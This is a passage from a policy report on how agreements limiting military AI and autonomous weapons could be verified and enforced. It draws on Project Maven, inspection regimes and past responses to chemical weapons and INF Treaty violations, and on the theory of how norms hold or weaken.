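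Maven was meant to find more targets faster, and the rise in strikes is consistent with that. But shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders no longer needed near certainty that civilians would be unharmed, and lower-ranking officers could approve strikes. These changes could account for the whole increase. If Maven made each strike somewhat safer, they could also have hidden that.

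The Intercept co-published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, with a subheadline saying there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. That is accurate, but these data could hardly have provided such evidence. The article concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. If the Pentagon identified those strikes, researchers could compare them with unassisted strikes made in the same months under the same rules. The comparison could still mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for the harder cases.

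The death counts are also in dispute. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a running tally, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The study's minimums for four of those years total 104, more than the tally's minimum for the entire campaign, so the study probably includes weaker reports. In February 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in more than a decade of strikes and raids. If that count were right, there would have been almost no rise in civilian deaths.

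One strike from this period can be linked to Maven more directly. During the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the victims as three farm workers on their way home, two of whom died. The military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven's part became public only in 2026, more than six years after the strike. The best evidence of what the software did comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who had inside sources.

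### Nuclear command

Investigators of nuclear command would have even less evidence to work with, since they could not wait for an attack to study. The voluntary Biden–Xi statement of 2024 supports human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not stop software from influencing what the people making that decision believe. If a warning system wrongly classified a radar track as an incoming missile, a president might have minutes to respond, and acting on that error would not break the commitment to human control.

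Public documents show that AI is moving closer to these decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services. The strategy uses AI mainly to "make sense" of incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. This is evidence of AI in the surrounding network, but not of software being authorized to order a launch.

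A government can keep such arrangements secret for years. In 1985, the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a partly automatic system for launching its missiles after a devastating attack. Western publics learned of it only in 1993, when Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, described it using Russian sources.

Mittelsteadt's verification zones would in principle suit nuclear weapons better than cheap drones. A launch order travels through a few dedicated channels, and inspectors could trace each channel back to a person. But an enemy that traced these channels might learn how to block a launch order or forge one, so no nuclear power is likely to allow such inspections.

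### Chips and large training runs

Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres, where the largest models need so much equipment that it is hard to hide. Suppose a state trains a model with 10²⁶ calculations on 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. The run takes about 145 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws 28 megawatts throughout, as much as a town. Other governments could look for the chip purchases, the power supply and the cooling plant.

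Inspectors at a data centre would find a large computer at work but not its purpose. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrast this with chemical weapons inspection in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis from Uppsala University in Sweden. An inspector who finds the nerve agent sarin has found a weapon, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would need to see some of the data, the code or the finished model to tell which.

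*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent ways of overseeing data centres while keeping their contents confidential. These include security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. The proposals cover work that uses thousands of high-end chips.

Training a drone's recognition software takes far less computation than that. Ukraine's adviser says Russian drones usually run networks from the YOLOv5 family. The small version needs about 16.5 billion calculations to process one image, and roughly three times as many per image during training. A standard course makes 300 passes through 118,000 images, which takes a little under 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or about a fifty-millionth of the run described above. Its developers say training takes about two days on a single graphics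 chip of a type released in 2017. An army that starts from the published network and teaches it to recognise a few kinds of vehicle needs even less computation.

Monitoring training runs could also miss a large model used in a headquarters. An army may be able to license or download a model instead of training one, and running it for a few hundred officers takes far fewer chips than training it. To cover that use, an agreement would have to regulate the models that armies run as well as those that developers train.

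### Who would do the inspecting?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-country treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In treaties among many countries, an international body supplied the inspectors for 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms, apparently 18 out of 38.

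The three infer from this that a worldwide AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, with continuous remote monitoring as the first layer and site visits when something looked wrong. Past practice only partly supports them, since just over half of the multilateral mechanisms had no international inspectorate. Their case for automatic inspections is stronger. States have tended not to demand a special inspection when a great power backed the suspect, so the three want unusual computing activity to trigger one automatically. That might work for a data centre with meters on its power supply, but a drone unit at the front has nothing comparable to meter.

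Staffing would be difficult too. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures would also become outdated quickly. The chemical weapons treaty's procedures have largely lasted since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

In *Trust but Quantify*, a separate Uppsala project, Miars, Riley and colleagues examine whether governments design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They score 31 agreements on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, the inspectors' independence, whether inspections happen automatically, whether the treaty provides for states' own satellites and sensors, and how many phases of a weapon's life it covers. Users of their online tool can change the ranking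 by adjusting the weight of each feature. Giving more weight to inspectors' independence favours the chemical weapons treaty, while giving more to satellite monitoring favours the American–Soviet treaties.

The scores describe the rules on paper, which may have worked better or worse in practice, and deep access to a missile factory differs from deep access to code. The scores are still a useful checklist for the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons. With no outside verification, the draft would score at or near zero whatever weights were used.

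### What an inspection gives away

States leave such provisions out partly because an inspection can help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring must reveal enough to assure other states of compliance without endangering the inspected state. If no level of monitoring does both, the states won't reach an agreement, even when all of them would benefit from one.

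Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. When the technology is closely integrated with the rest of an army or economy, a close inspection reveals more about that army or economy. A drone's recognition software has both problems. The same module and almost the same network could run a warehouse robot, and on the drone they may share a computer with jam-resistant navigation software.

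Disclosing a neural network is especially risky because an enemy with a copy could test thousands of camouflage patterns against it on an office computer until one worked. Türkiye's refusal in Geneva to have source code or training data shared is therefore understandable, though it may have had other reasons too. Daley's warning about monitoring data centres rests on the same conflict between verification and secrecy.

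Optimists reply that inspectors can often check what matters without seeing much else. Mittelsteadt thinks engineers who know that foreigners will examine the weapon-release unit can keep secret technology out of it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, is a good precedent. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted.

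Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, doubt that anyone can do the same for AI. The neutron detector gave a physical measurement that any trained expert could check against an objective standard. They argue that no equivalent measurement can show that an AI system will behave dangerously before it causes harm. Researchers are studying what the internal parts of neural networks do, but their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

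The objection is strong against rules about how a system will behave, such as the draft's ban on weapons whose effects the attackers cannot anticipate, but weaker against rules about what a system can command. An inspector can check whether a wire runs from the AI computer to the missile launcher without understanding how the AI works. This would help with large drones that carry missiles, but not with drones that are themselves missiles, because those always need the wire.

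For targeting software, a narrow disclosure might give a few details about each target, such as the date of the newest image anyone had examined and how long a person spent on the file. In the Minab case, those two details would have been useful to inspectors and revealed little about how Maven works. But they would have come from the Pentagon's own computers, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that nobody had altered them after the strike.

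## What happened when states were caught breaking other weapons bans?

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so the evidence on how states treat violators comes from bans on chemical weapons and missiles. In each of the following four cases, the accuser could point to a binding rule. Iraq used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", to its allies in Southeast Asia. Syria's government gassed its opponents during a civil war. Russia built the 9M729, a cruise missile that the United States said broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

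| Case | Act | First evidence | Who assigned blame, and when | Response | What the accused did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1983–88 | By November 1983 | US, March 1984; UN, March 1986 | Condemnation, while the US restored relations | Used gas more often |
| Yellow rain | Alleged from 1975 | Refugee reports from 1975 | US, September 1981; UN experts undecided | Three allies agreed, most states kept quiet | Denied it |
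| Syria, Ghouta | 21 August 2013 | Same day | US, 30 August 2013; UN team had no mandate | Threat of force, then a disarmament deal | Gave up declared stocks, used chlorine from 2014 |
| Syria, Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Same day | US, within days; UN–OPCW team, October 2017 | US strike within three days | Denied it, attacked again |
| Syria, Douma | 7 April 2018 | Same day | US and allies, within days; OPCW, January 2023 | US, British and French strikes after seven days | Denied it |
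| Russia, 9M729 | Tests from about 2008 | US concern by 2011 | US, July 2014; NATO, December 2018 | US left the treaty in August 2019 | Denied it, kept the missile |

### Iraq: proof in days, blame in years

SIPRI's *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq-Iran War* (1984) confirms that Iran and Iraq had both joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of poison gas in war. Iran complained to the UN Secretary-General on 3 November 1983. It sent 15 more letters before the Secretary-General sent anyone to investigate, according to the *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2002) by Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations. The 2002 letter is Iran's account, but it quotes UN documents at length.

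*Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, shows that American intelligence was already describing "almost daily" Iraqi use of chemical weapons in November 1983. The Reagan administration had decided that an Iranian victory would harm American interests. Officials chose to do little beyond monitoring, citing neutrality, the need to protect sources and the low odds of success. Reagan's envoy, Donald Rumsfeld, did not mention chemical weapons when he met Saddam Hussein that December. He raised them with Iraq's foreign minister as one of several things that made it harder to help Iraq.

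Once UN specialists reached the battlefield, chemical analysis took less than a week. The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) describes how four specialists, from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland, found an unexploded bomb leaking in the desert on 14 March 1984, a day after a reported attack. Iranian volunteers removed the damaged fuse, and the specialists supervised the sampling. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland both identified mustard gas by 19 March. The laboratories also found the nerve agent tabun in liquid the specialists were given from a bomb said to have fallen on 17 March. This second sample was weaker evidence about the attack because an Iranian soldier had collected it and the specialists never saw the bomb.

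The Secretary-General had asked the investigators whether anyone had used chemical weapons, of what type and how widely, but not who had used them. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1984), issued on 30 March, condemns the attacks without naming Iraq. The day before, an Iraqi diplomat had asked the Americans for a statement that named no country, instead of a resolution. The US government had also told its UN delegate to lobby for "no decision" on Iran's draft resolution.

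The United States took some action against Iraq's use of chemical weapons. The State Department stopped a shipment of 22,000 pounds of a chemical ingredient on 3 March 1984 and publicly blamed Iraq for gas attacks two days later. But the two countries restored diplomatic relations that November. A State Department paper from the same month credits a private American protest in November 1983 with stopping Iraqi gas attacks until February 1984. The pause may have had more to do with the fighting, since Iraq's army was expecting a major Iranian offensive in February and publicly threatened the invaders with an "annihilation insecticide".

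In March 1986, 28 months after Iran first complained of chemical attacks, the UN Secretary-General reported that Iraqi forces were responsible, and the Security Council's members condemned them by name. Iraq called the matter a "secondary issue". By July 1988, UN specialists were reporting that the attacks had become more intense and frequent.

The worst chemical attack of the Iran–Iraq War came in March 1988 in Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, where Iran said about 5,000 people died. American officials suggested that Iran shared the blame. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* traces part of their reasoning to a US Defense Intelligence Agency update, which attributed most of the casualties to cyanogen chloride. The agency believed that Iraq had never used this gas and that Iran had shown interest in it, so the accusation may have been conjecture.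 The UN sent a single doctor, who examined patients in Iran and confirmed chemical injuries. Establishing who had dropped the bombs would have required weapons experts in Halabja. In May the Security Council called on both sides to refrain from using chemical weapons.

### Yellow rain: an accusation ahead of its evidence

Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, said in Berlin on 13 September 1981 that his government had "physical evidence" of toxin warfare. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons for use against resistance fighters in Laos and Cambodia, and of using them itself in Afghanistan. Those actions would have broken the Geneva Protocol and the 1972 biological weapons convention.

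*The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) describes the evidence behind the charge. Hmong refugees from Laos had been reporting poisonous clouds and sticky yellow drops since 1975. Defectors and secret intelligence seemed to support their reports, and a laboratory at the University of Minnesota had found three toxins on leaves and stems from Cambodia. The UN General Assembly had already voted for an investigation, but Laos and Vietnam would not let the investigators in. In December 1982 the UN experts reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence.

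By then a British defence scientist had examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials said the Soviets must have added the pollen to carry the poison into people's lungs. Meselson and Robinson (2008) explain in *The Yellow Rain Affair* why this could not be right. The pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, no two spots had the same mixture, and the grains were hollow, as if something had digested them. Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist, recognised the description as that of bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more.

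The laboratory results also failed to hold up. The Minnesota laboratory found its highest concentration of toxin in a sample that a plane had allegedly sprayed seven months before the laboratory received it. Neither the US Army's laboratory nor Britain's found any toxin in its portion of the sample. The Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples in all and found no toxin in any of them. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed in storage, and Tucker cites a US Navy experiment in which they disappeared from leaves in under a week. But if the toxins decay that fast on plants, it is hard to see how so much remained in the Minnesota sample after seven months.

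The interviews had problems too. Hmong leaders chose which refugees the Americans met, and many refugees hoped that cooperating would win them asylum. A joint State and Defense Department team began checking the stories in late 1983. One man who had claimed to see attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, and he had never seen one. In 1985 the team told Washington that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The US government did not publicly acknowledge this, and it never withdrew the charge.

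Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, instead conclude from 8,529 pages of declassified documents that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, though no definitive judgement is possible. Refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 matched known battles or flights more than 60 per cent of the time, but villages under regular air attack would produce many such matches even if no such weapons were used. They also note that bee droppings cannot explain the reports from Afghanistan. However, Robert Gates conceded at his 1991 confirmation hearing to head the CIA that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been false.

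The two sides disagree about who tested positive. Katz and Singer count 146 alleged victims, 26 of whom had toxins in their samples, and report no toxins in any comparison sample. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report by an American military intelligence analyst that lists 24 positives among 146 people identified as comparison cases. Because both totals are 146, the two accounts may describe the same people under different labels. If those people were the comparison group, the blood and urine tests are worthless as evidence of an attack.

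The public evidence does not support Haig's charge, though some chemical weapon may still have been used in Laos or Cambodia. Canada, Britain and France endorsed the charge at the time, while Australia openly doubted it. Most of the other countries that investigated said nothing, partly because they feared harming US–Soviet arms control. The Soviet Union denied the charge and blamed the toxins on elephant grass that the Americans had supposedly planted in Vietnam.

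### Syria: missiles in days, findings in months or years

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. UN investigators had arrived in the capital three days earlier to investigate earlier reports of chemical weapons use. They confirmed on 16 September that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that the Security Council never agreed on a process to find out. Customary law already prohibited the attack, although Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans owning such weapons.

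On 30 August 2013, the United States blamed Syria's government for the chemical attack, and President Obama proposed bombing Syria. The British parliament had voted the day before against taking part. Prime Minister David Cameron told members that the Iraq war had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. Obama then asked Congress for approval. His Secretary of State, John Kerry, said Syria could avoid an attack by giving up its chemical arsenal, and Russia took up the idea. Under a deal reached that September, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014.

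The political scientist Richard Price argued in Good Authority in April 2017 that the deal removed far more of these weapons than any military attack would have. That seems right, but Syria had not declared everything. *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Syria's new authorities and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, found an undeclared cache.

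Reports of chlorine bombs in Syria began in 2014. Factories and waterworks use chlorine, and anyone may own it, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using it as a weapon. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team with the power to name attackers. The following year the team blamed the Syrian government for at least three attacks and the Islamic State for one. Russia rejected the findings and, with China, vetoed sanctions.

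Sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Within three days the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack had come from. President Bashar al-Assad called the reports a fabrication, while Russia said Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel chemical store. On 24 October Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN-OPCW investigation team's mandate. Two days later the team held Syria responsible, partly because impurities in the sarin matched the government's stock of a key ingredient. The team closed in November.

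An attack on Douma, in the Ghouta area, followed on 7 April 2018. RAND's *A Norm in Crisis* (2018) puts the reported death toll at over 40 and notes that Russia dismissed the reports as false. The United States, Britain and France bombed three sites a week after the attack, before OPCW inspectors reached the scene. In March 2019 the inspectors reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used chlorine there, but again could not assign blame.

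In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to create a team that could assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria. This Investigation and Identification Team published its first findings in April 2020, on three attacks from March 2017. (Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* gives 2020 as the year of the attacks themselves.) On 27 January 2023, almost five years after the Douma attack, the team blamed the Syrian air force for it.

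International investigators confirmed both of the quick verdicts that had led to air strikes. The strikes had limited effect. According to the OPCW team, a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018, ten months after the first American strike. After the 2018 strikes, the United States accused Syria of one more chlorine attack, in May 2019, and nobody has confirmed another on the scale of Douma. Fear of more strikes may explain the decline, but by then the government had also recaptured Ghouta and had less need for gas.

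The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). The main change was in the government, after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) describes the first destruction work since 2014. The new authorities also gave the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). The same agency reported that the OPCW's director-general praised their cooperation in November (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). This fits what Roberts had found by 2001, that compliance rarely returned without a change of regime.

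### The INF Treaty: a response that ended the rule

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It banned making and testing them as well as deploying them, so a country could break it in peacetime. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under close inspection. The inspections ended in 2001. After that, each side had its own satellites and sensors to detect violations, and the two sides could raise complaints in a joint forum, the Special Verification Commission.

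Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had allegedly got round the ban. The treaty let a country test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either test might have looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

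American officials later said that Russia had first tested the missile in 2008 and that they had become seriously concerned in 2011. They raised it with Moscow in May 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. In March 2017 an American general told Congress that Russia had deployed the missile. To protect their sources, officials gave few details and did not publish the missile's Russian name until late 2017, so Russia could reply that it did not know which missile they meant.

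Russia denied any breach and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States and several allies did not attend, but they would have learned little about the range from looking at a canister.

NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 2018. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Iklé called this kind of response restorative.

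The case for leaving was that five years of complaints had changed nothing and only one side was still keeping the treaty. President Trump also wanted to leave because China had never joined and was free to build the banned missiles. The withdrawal did not remove the 9M729. Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles where the United States had not, then dropped the promise in August 2025. That October, Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing 9M729s at his country.

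### Why speed and proof were not enough

Laboratories identified Iraq's mustard gas within a week, yet Iraq faced almost no consequences. The United States took years to build its case against Russia's 9M729 missile, then responded by withdrawing from the INF Treaty, which ended it. In both cases, other American interests mattered more than how quickly the evidence arrived. The United States wanted Iraq to avoid defeat in the 1980s and wanted new missiles in Asia by 2018. The 2013 deal on Syria's chemical weapons worked as far as it did because the American threat was credible enough to worry Russia, and Russia had enough influence to make Assad accept.

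Much of the delay in assigning blame was political. The UN teams that investigated in 1984 and 2013 had no mandate to name the attacker, so better instruments would not have helped them. The joint team for Syria had that mandate but depended on the Security Council, where Russia, Syria's ally, could shut it down. Russia could not block the team's successor because a majority of OPCW members could create it over Russia's objections. If states want a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons, they will have to write it into the treaty, and negotiating that treaty by consensus would give likely violators a chance to keep it out.

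The harm from a weak accusation is harder to measure. Roberts blamed the yellow rain accusations for some of the later distrust of American evidence. Yet when the United States accused Iraq of using gas in March 1984, at the height of that dispute, UN specialists confirmed the charge three weeks later. They also had their samples tested for fungal toxins and found none. An accuser with a poor record can apparently still succeed if someone else does the testing.

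According to Tucker, the public case for the American bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant in 1998 rested on one soil sample, which no neutral laboratory had checked and whose chain of custody nobody had documented. He suggests matching the standard of proof to the purpose. Evidence that makes a violation more likely than not may justify a public warning or a demand for an inspection, but punishment should require something close to criminal proof. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, objected that "the world is not a courtroom" and that waiting for certainty about yellow rain would have risked thousands of lives. Tucker accepts that governments must sometimes act on incomplete evidence, provided the gaps remain despite careful work.

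### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Mustard gas has no ordinary use on a battlefield, so a laboratory that finds it in a bomb has found a banned weapon. But autonomy may be only a software setting, and a wrecked drone may not reveal which setting the crew chose.

Chlorine is a closer parallel to military AI. At Douma, inspectors found two ordinary industrial gas cylinders, and much of the argument since has been about how they got there. Two former inspectors disputed the official account, and one leaked engineering assessment suggested that people had placed the cylinders by hand. The OPCW stood by its findings. In a dispute over a drone, both sides would probably also agree on what the object was but disagree about how it was used.

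The 9M729 resembles an autonomous weapon in a different way, because the treaty banned it for a capability, its range, that isn't visible when the missile is parked. But demonstrating that range takes a long flight, which other countries can track. A drone that chooses its own target in a test may look from a distance just like one controlled by a pilot.

American officials investigating yellow rain assumed there had been an attack, so when they found pollen they treated it as part of the weapon. Someone who assumes that a drone was autonomous could misread an AI chip in the same way. One safeguard would be to compare the suspect drone with wrecks from attacks in which a pilot is known to have been flying. If those wrecks contain the same chip, software and list of target classes, finding them in the suspect drone proves little.

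Disarmament would also be harder to confirm for military AI than for chemical weapons, because an army could hand over every drone it owned and keep the targeting software on a memory card. In Syria, ships could carry away the declared chemicals, and more than a decade later searchers could still find those the government had kept back.

Digital evidence is easier to share and check than physical samples. Testing a leaf uses it up, and the laboratories in the yellow rain dispute could argue for years over whether a toxin had decayed. If investigators recover a drone's memory intact, they can send identical copies to laboratories in ten countries and use a hash to show that nobody has altered the copies. The laboratories should then at least be able to agree on what the software was.

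## How does the response to a violation change a norm?

Iraq used poison gas for years in its war with Iran and faced almost no penalty. Yet in 1993 governments agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a stricter ban than the one Iraq had broken. A norm is a shared expectation among states about acceptable conduct, whether or not a treaty contains it. The norm against chemical weapons had more support after Iraq's years of violations than before them. Iraq's attacks were not the only cause, since the end of the Cold War also made a treaty easier to reach. If investigators expose an autonomous attack, other governments' reactions may likewise affect the future rule more than the attack itself does.

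### Why a broken norm can survive

Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International Organization*, argued that violations do not refute a norm the way a single counterexample can refute a law of physics. The rule against drunk driving, for example, is not refuted even if half the population drives drunk. Whether the rule survives depends on many things, including how the community judges the offence and what it does about it.

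Kratochwil and Ruggie therefore wanted scholars to study what governments say after a breach, and how others answer, as well as who complied. In 1968, after the May unrest, France imposed emergency limits on imports and asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding", which they gave even though the trade agreement provided no basis for the limits. By asking, France treated free trade as the rule and its own limits as an exception, though other scholars took the episode as a sign that respect for the agreement was eroding.

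One objection is that a norm becomes almost impossible to disprove if both obeying it and lying about violating it count as evidence for it. Kratochwil and Ruggie did accept that conduct alone is enough to show that a norm has failed when violations are "widespread, persistent, and unexcused". They also accepted that governments can manipulate what they say and that powerful states' excuses may be judged more leniently, so an excuse needs the same scrutiny as any other evidence.

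### How a norm spreads

Kratochwil and Ruggie were mostly concerned with norms that states already held. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages by which a new norm takes hold. During emergence, which many norms never get past, campaigners persuade a first group of states. Henry Dunant, for example, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later promoted a treaty protecting the wounded and those who treat them. If enough states join, a cascade follows, in which others adopt the norm because they want to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. With internalisation, people stop debating the norm, and few now ask whether army medics deserve protection.

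Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before a third of states have adopted the norm. They call this threshold tentative and say nobody has explained why tipping happens. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 countries, then spread to about 48 more in twenty years. Some 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Which states join also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm would fail in its purpose without it. France and Britain, which both made mines, backed the ban in mid-1997, and the norm spread even though the United States stayed out.

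Campaigners counted 98 states in November 2026, about half the UN's members, so human control over weapons has passed the threshold by number of states. But some of those states are only open to negotiations, which is much less than adopting a norm. The United States, Russia and Israel all develop autonomous weapons and voted against the October resolution. Petrova's study of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions gives some reason for optimism. She argues that new norms can take off *because* great powers oppose them, when campaigners and leading states push together. Whether that would work for autonomous weapons probably depends on how much armies would lose by giving them up.

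Finnemore and Sikkink argue that writing a norm into law settles what counts as a violation and gives states procedures for coordinating disapproval and sanctions. They thought such law had been essential to the nearly universal sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments that disliked the Zaporizhzhia strike had no such law on autonomous weapons to invoke.

However, a norm can exist before the law does, and one sign is that governments feel obliged to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States justifying its use of mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm.

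### Did Syria weaken the taboo on gas?

Syria's chemical attacks offer a good test of these ideas because scholars have looked at the same reactions and disagreed about them.

Price, who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, argued in 2013 that the Ghouta attack was reinforcing it. Both sides in the war denied using gas, so neither claimed a right to use it. Governments and newspapers condemned the attack, whereas most governments had largely ignored Iraq's gas attacks. Syria then joined the convention, which left only six states outside it. Price also saw no "stampede" of other governments wanting to use gas. He thought the Bush administration had done more damage to the norm against torture, because many governments might follow its example.

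By 2017, Price was less confident than he had been in 2013. After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, he wrote in Good Authority (2017) that the lack of a response to Syria's chlorine bombs was "a serious failure to reinforce the taboo", and he thought it had encouraged President Assad to continue. He still found it striking that every accused party, even the Islamic State, had denied using gas. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (2019) concluded that the overall trend did not indicate erosion. That conclusion is easier to defend than his 2013 claim, since a norm can survive without growing stronger.

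In a 2016 article for E-International Relations, Brett Edwards and Mattia Cacciatori accepted that events in Syria had shown how seriously governments take chemical weapons, but denied that this alone proved the norm had become stronger. They were mainly concerned about borderline cases. A taboo works partly because people stop asking why a weapon is forbidden, which also makes them reluctant to examine those cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use some chemicals that armies may not use in war. In 2002 the Russian authorities used an incapacitating gas to end a siege in a Moscow theatre, and it killed at least 125 hostages. If states develop such gases for policing and then use them in conflicts that are part war and part counter-terrorism, the ban could shrink even while everyone still condemns sarin. Edwards and Cacciatori were warning of a future risk and did not claim that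 this had happened in Syria.

A ban on autonomous weapons could shrink in a similar way. Governments might agree to condemn a drone that hunts people by itself, while officers approve software-generated targets too quickly to check them.

Bentley (2016), in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, argues that governments used the taboo strategically to pursue their own policies, and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva, endorsed Betcy Jose's related complaint that the world was rallying to protect the ban on gas while ignoring the more basic norm against killing civilians. Price replied that some 100,000 deaths from other weapons had not moved any country to act, so concern about gas had not prevented a rescue that would otherwise have happened. Carpenter still worried that the focus on gas might have made other atrocities easier, but agreed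 that this claim needed evidence.

These criticisms are more about whether the taboo did any good than whether it weakened. A government that invokes a norm for selfish reasons presumably expects others to care about it.

Tezcür and Horschig challenge Price more directly. They examined chemical attacks since the early twentieth century, including in colonial wars of the 1920s and 1930s and later civil wars in the Middle East, and concluded that the norm had never been universal. Outsiders reacted weakly when they saw the victims as beyond the civilised order. Tezcür and Horschig also cite the lack of any international reaction to credible allegations that Sudan had used chemical weapons in Darfur in 2016.

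Price accepts much of this history. He wrote that governments had "more quietly tolerated" gas outside the industrialised world, but argued that Syria broke the pattern. Comparing Syria with Iraq cannot settle the matter, because the attackers differed too. In the 1980s Washington wanted Iraq to avoid defeat, while Assad was an ally of Russia. Governments may have cared more about who the attacker was than about who the victims were. To separate the two explanations, scholars would need cases in which a friendly government gassed people whom outsiders sympathised with, or a hostile one gassed people whom they did not.

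Public condemnation may also be stronger than people's private opposition. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* argues that some citizens privately support using chemical weapons but fear disapproval if they say so. The norm still has some force if people have to hide this support, but it might collapse quickly once a few of them spoke openly.

### What would settle the dispute

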